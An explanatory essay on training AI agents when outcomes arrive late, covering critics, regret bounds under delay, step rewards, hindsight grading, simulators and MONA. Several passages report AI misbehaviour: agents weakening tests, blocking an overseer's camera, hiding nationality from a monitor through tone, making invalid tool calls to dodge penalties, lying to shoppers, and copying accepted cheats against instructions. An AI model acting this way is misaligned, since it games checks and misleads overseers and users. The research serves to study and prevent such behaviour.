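Many training methods use a critic, a second model that estimates how much reward is still to come. If the estimate rises after a step, that step gets credit. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested critics on simulated household tasks and online shopping. They stopped a run partway, tried several next actions and finished the task several times from each. They compared the critic's ranking of the actions with the results. The critic's ranking got closer to random guessing the further a decision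 was from the end of the task.

They have the critic also predict whether the task will succeed. If the predicted chance falls from 80% to 70% when the agent skips the log search, that step gets a credit of −0.10. The training software gives these credits less weight when the predictions have been unreliable. The method raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points. But a run counted as a success if it passed the benchmark's check at the end, so the same critic would give the shop's agent no credit for protecting a report that no test covers.

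Real delays make the problem harder because a later event, such as a change in tax rules, can make sound work look like a failure. Training on that result would discourage good work.

### What delay costs in theory

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, studied a simpler problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from the same options and receives the results late. They measured the cost as regret, the reward that the best single option would have earned minus the reward the learner actually earned. If *r*ₜ(*a*) is the reward for option *a* in round *t*, and *a*ₜ is the learner's choice, the regret after *n* rounds is

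*R*ₙ = maxₐ Σ *r*ₜ(*a*) − Σ *r*ₜ(*a*ₜ).

In a stochastic problem, each option's results are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change. Let Δᵢ be how much worse option *i* is than the best one on average, and *G*ᵢ the largest number of its results that are outstanding at any one time. Then

E[*R*ₙ] ≤ E[*R*ₙ without delay] + Σ Δᵢ E[*G*ᵢ].

An adversarial problem makes no assumption about where the results come from, so the best option may change at any time. If *f*(*n*) limits the regret without delay and *G* is the largest total number of outstanding results, then

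E[*R*ₙ] ≤ (E[*G*] + 1) · *f*(*n* / (E[*G*] + 1)).

Delay therefore adds a fixed amount to the limit in the stochastic case and multiplies it in the adversarial case. Suppose the shop makes one change a day, chooses between two methods, and waits 80 days for each result. In the stochastic case, suppose one method succeeds 10 percentage points more often than the other. In the adversarial case, if the limit without delay is √*n*, the delay multiplies it by √81, or 9.

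| Changes made | Extra failures from delay, stochastic | Limit without delay, adversarial | Limit with delay, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | At most 8 | 20 | 180 |
| 1,600 | At most 8 | 40 | 360 |

The difference comes from how much the learner can reuse past results. When the odds are stable, all results for a method are equally informative, so the delay hurts the learner mainly through the choices it makes while waiting. When the odds aren't stable, Joulani and colleagues run 81 copies of the learner in turn. Each copy waits for its own last result and sees only one result in 81. Fudenberg and colleagues used the same technique to sustain cooperation when results come late.

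The shop's situation falls between the two. One model's error rate on one kind of change may be fairly stable, but the models and the shop's software both change. Even the additive loss can be large. Ten changes a day with a 180-day delay leave 1,800 results outstanding, and the same 10-point gap could then lead to 180 more failures. These formulas give upper limits, and Joulani and colleagues' proof that delay must cause losses this large covers only the case where the learner sees what every option would have earned. The formulas also leave out the problem of finding the right step among 400.

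### Rewarding progress before the end

Developers have several ways to avoid the wait or make better use of it.

| Response | Source of the reward | Wait after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Step rewards | Checks or human labels on each step | None |
| Learned predictor | A model's estimate of the final result | None |
| Hindsight grading | The real outcome | The full delay, unless old cases will do |
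| Simulated future | The outcome in a simulator | Minutes or hours |
| MONA | An overseer's forecast of each step's value | None |

*ProCredit* (2026) rewards individual steps by running the acceptance checks during the task as well as at the end. If a step raises the number of passed checks from four to six out of ten, that step gets the credit. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, the method achieved the highest completion rate at all three model sizes tested. The model gets earlier feedback on which steps helped, but the checks are the same, so finding the finance program would still earn no reward.

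People can label steps that no automatic check covers, but the work is laborious. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes an earlier study in which labelling each step of a mathematical solution worked much better than grading only the answer, but took 800,000 human labels. A person can usually tell whether a line of algebra is right by reading it, but to label the steps of the migration, they would have to know about the quarter-end report.

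A learned predictor estimates the final reward from part of a run. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) have a model write a rubric for each task and stage, using summaries of related past tasks. In training, their method beat one that used complete runs by 1.9 percentage points and needed 52.7% fewer tokens. But it predicts only the test result at the end of the run. To predict what happens in month six, a developer needs past runs with six-month results, just as the shop needed past customers to build its index for the emails.

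Goodhart's law is a particular danger here, because training reinforces whatever behavior raises the score. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, for example, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) first trained a model on a daily score for restocking single products in a simulated wholesale business. The daily score went up, but the result over 90 days got worse.

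### Grading old work once the results are known

In hindsight grading, the developer stores the agent's run, waits for the outcome and then calculates the reward. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with forecasts of real events. Each evening, three small open models searched the web and estimated the chance that each of about 500 events would happen. The next evening, software looked up the results and trained the models on the stored runs. For a forecast *p*, the reward was −(*p* − *z*)², where *z* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% earned −0.04 if the event happened and −0.64 if it didn't.

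After eight days, the models' forecasts were generally more accurate and their stated probabilities more reliable. This shows that stored runs can be useful for training, but the delay tested was only one day. With a 180-day delay, eight rounds would take almost four years.

In a five-day check, about 36% of the results were also missing when the software looked for them. Han and colleagues discarded those questions. Discarding them is risky if bad outcomes take longer to appear than good ones. If the shop discarded every migration that had no result after 30 days, its training data would include the quick failures but not the broken refund report.

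A model can also learn to exploit the discarded cases. Cursor used to leave out runs in which Composer made an invalid tool request. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a bad reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting those runs as failures. Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. An agent could likewise learn to produce work whose outcome nobody can establish, so a developer shouldn't treat a missing result as harmless.

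Cursor's users normally react within an hour. The company's training produced a version of its agent whose edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but thinks it will be clearer because users will judge finished work.

A developer can avoid the wait by using events that have already happened. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave a model only the news available before a chosen date, asked for a forecast and graded the forecast against the known result. They trained on 5,120 events. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's average squared error fell from 0.247 to 0.179, compared with 0.211 for a model seven times as large without this training.

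This works well for forecasts because a forecast doesn't change the event. The shop can't tell from the recorded outcome of its old migration how a different one would have turned out, because the migration itself affects what happens next. The shop could still train a model on its history to predict which past changes failed, and then have that model review new work.

Once a result is known, the developer still has to find the step that caused it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has the model itself reassess its earlier actions in light of a successful outcome. A similar review on day 80 might identify the missing log search, but an explanation produced after the event can sound convincing and still be wrong.

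### Simulating the months that follow

A simulator can simulate three months in hours, which restores most of the rounds of learning lost by waiting for real outcomes. SWE-CI, which replays months of changes to real software, could do this for code.

Bansal and colleagues simulated a fresh-food wholesaler. An agent buys stock on 90 simulated mornings, and restaurants that receive short deliveries order less several weeks later. Only 3 of 16 leading models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. In quarters where customers could react this way, the agents connected falling orders with their own short deliveries in 21.4% of runs. They made this connection and protected every customer within three days in only 3.7% of runs.

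The researchers then trained an open model by restarting it from mornings in earlier runs. They tested it before and after training, with the same instructions, on a business it had not seen. The share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. The model recognised hidden demand about as often after training (85.6% of the time) as before (84.7%), but it kept its promises to customers much more consistently. Average profit rose by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the gain may be due to chance. The model still kept too little stock, so it had to buy expensive emergency supplies to protect customers.

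Simulating outcomes can also correct a grader that rates bad advice too highly. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advised simulated shoppers, and another language model rated the advice. When the rater judged the advice right after the conversation, training raised satisfaction but pushed the real value of the purchases below zero. For example, the chatbot learned to claim that a television had a resolution it lacked. When the rater saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before judging the advice, training raised both satisfaction and real value.

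All of this depends on what the simulator contains. If its designer had known about the old finance program, the shop could have tested that program on day 0. Hiding a different old program in each practice company makes a simulator more useful for teaching general habits, such as searching for unknown programs that read the data.

### MONA's rewards for foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, at Google DeepMind, take nearly the opposite approach to hindsight grading. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Their concern is plans that take several steps, such as weakening a test first and exploiting it later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a later reward also strengthens the earlier steps that made it possible. MONA removes that link by training each step only on

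*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *s* is the current situation, *a* the action, *r*ᴵ the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ the overseer's approval. The overseer bases that approval on a forecast of how useful the action will be, not on what happens afterwards. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests that poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on hidden, high-quality tests.

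In the second, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided each case from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model conveyed nationality through its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor checking for mentions of nationality missed this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

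The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box. An agent that planned many steps ahead learned to block the camera with one box and score twice, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's forecasts, the MONA agent had to plan further ahead to do the task. Even with large errors, they could find a planning length at which it did the task without blocking the camera.

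MONA's protection fails if the approval depends on real outcomes. In another version of the loan test, a fixed copy of a model finished each case and its decision determined the approval, and the trained model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues therefore warn against hindsight feedback, even though Liang and colleagues found that it made a chatbot more honest. The two results concern different dangers. Hindsight feedback helps when a rater is misled about a single answer, while MONA helps when an agent can use early steps to manipulate a later result. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected test answers.

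MONA also helps with slow tasks because nobody has to wait for the outcome. But the approval is only as accurate as the overseer's forecast, and an overseer who has never heard of the finance program won't reward the agent for searching for it. After day 80, the overseer can start approving such searches in new migrations. The approval is then still a forecast that a person understands, but the more closely it follows past outcomes, the more MONA resembles ordinary training.

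An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems much more capable than today's. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think people can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

### How a wrong acceptance spreads

When a check wrongly accepts an agent's work, the mistake can influence other agents long before late evidence arrives, even without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to suit that test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Most agents could read a record of teammates' code, with labels showing which submissions the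 automatic check had accepted.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat reviewed by another AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, but the audit had its own comparison group, in which 96% of agents copied the accepted cheat. The reversal therefore helped, but most agents still cheated. Timing also mattered for warnings. After an honest agent warned the team, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted.

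Simply stating the acceptance rule also increased cheating. Of 68 agents working alone who were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and weren't told this.

Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

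The technology site tbreak reports on a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in a simple proof checker, and fake solutions to the remaining problems spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. Other agents noticed the fakes and complained.

These experiments involved deliberate rule-breaking, whereas the shop's agent missed a program it didn't know about. Vaid's tasks all had one faulty test, most of the experiments planted the first cheat, and 14 of the 17 used a single model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, an operator whose agents learn from shared examples has reason to be careful about labeling work "accepted". If the shop saves its migration on day 0 as an example for future work, other agents may have copied the incomplete search dozens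 of times by day 80. The shop should keep such examples out of shared memory and training data until final acceptance, or at least label them as unproven.

### Whether good habits carry over

Developers could avoid much of this difficulty if agents learned good habits on tasks that can be checked quickly and kept them on tasks whose outcomes arrive late. An agent that learned to look for hidden dependencies in hour-long exercises might do the same in a real migration. But such exercises might instead teach an agent to satisfy whatever check comes at the end.

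Training on one task can make an agent better or worse at unrelated ones, depending on how its work is graded. The strongest evidence comes from one experiment, in which Liang and colleagues trained chatbots only on shopping advice, then tested them on truthfulness, invented facts, flattery and privacy. Chatbots whose graders had seen simulated outcomes improved on these tests, while those trained on immediate ratings became worse than before training.

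Other results also suggest that the effects of training can carry over to new tasks in helpful or harmful ways. The forecasters that Turtel and colleagues trained on automatically written questions also did better on questions written by people. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* uses open models to repeat an Anthropic experiment in which learning to cheat on coding tasks led to wider misbehaviour, and reports some of the same effect.

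The extent to which cheating carries over to new problems also varies. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted also cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. However, these agents had only read about cheating, and training might leave a more lasting habit.

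None of these studies followed an agent's real work for months, so the case for relying on carry-over is still weak. Carry-over is most plausible for general habits that a quick check can reward, such as searching logs or admitting what the agent hasn't tested. It is less plausible for knowledge that comes only from experience, such as which programs a finance department runs at quarter-end. A quick check that rewards speed and overlooks hidden damage will probably teach the wrong habit in either case.

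A developer could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same short migrations. The grader would run only the visible tests for the first copy, but for the second it would also move the clock forward and run programs the agent had not been told about. Both copies would then do migrations with a different kind of late fault, such as a rounding error that grows with each order. If the second copy left fewer of those faults, that would be good evidence that the habit of looking beyond the tests had carried over.
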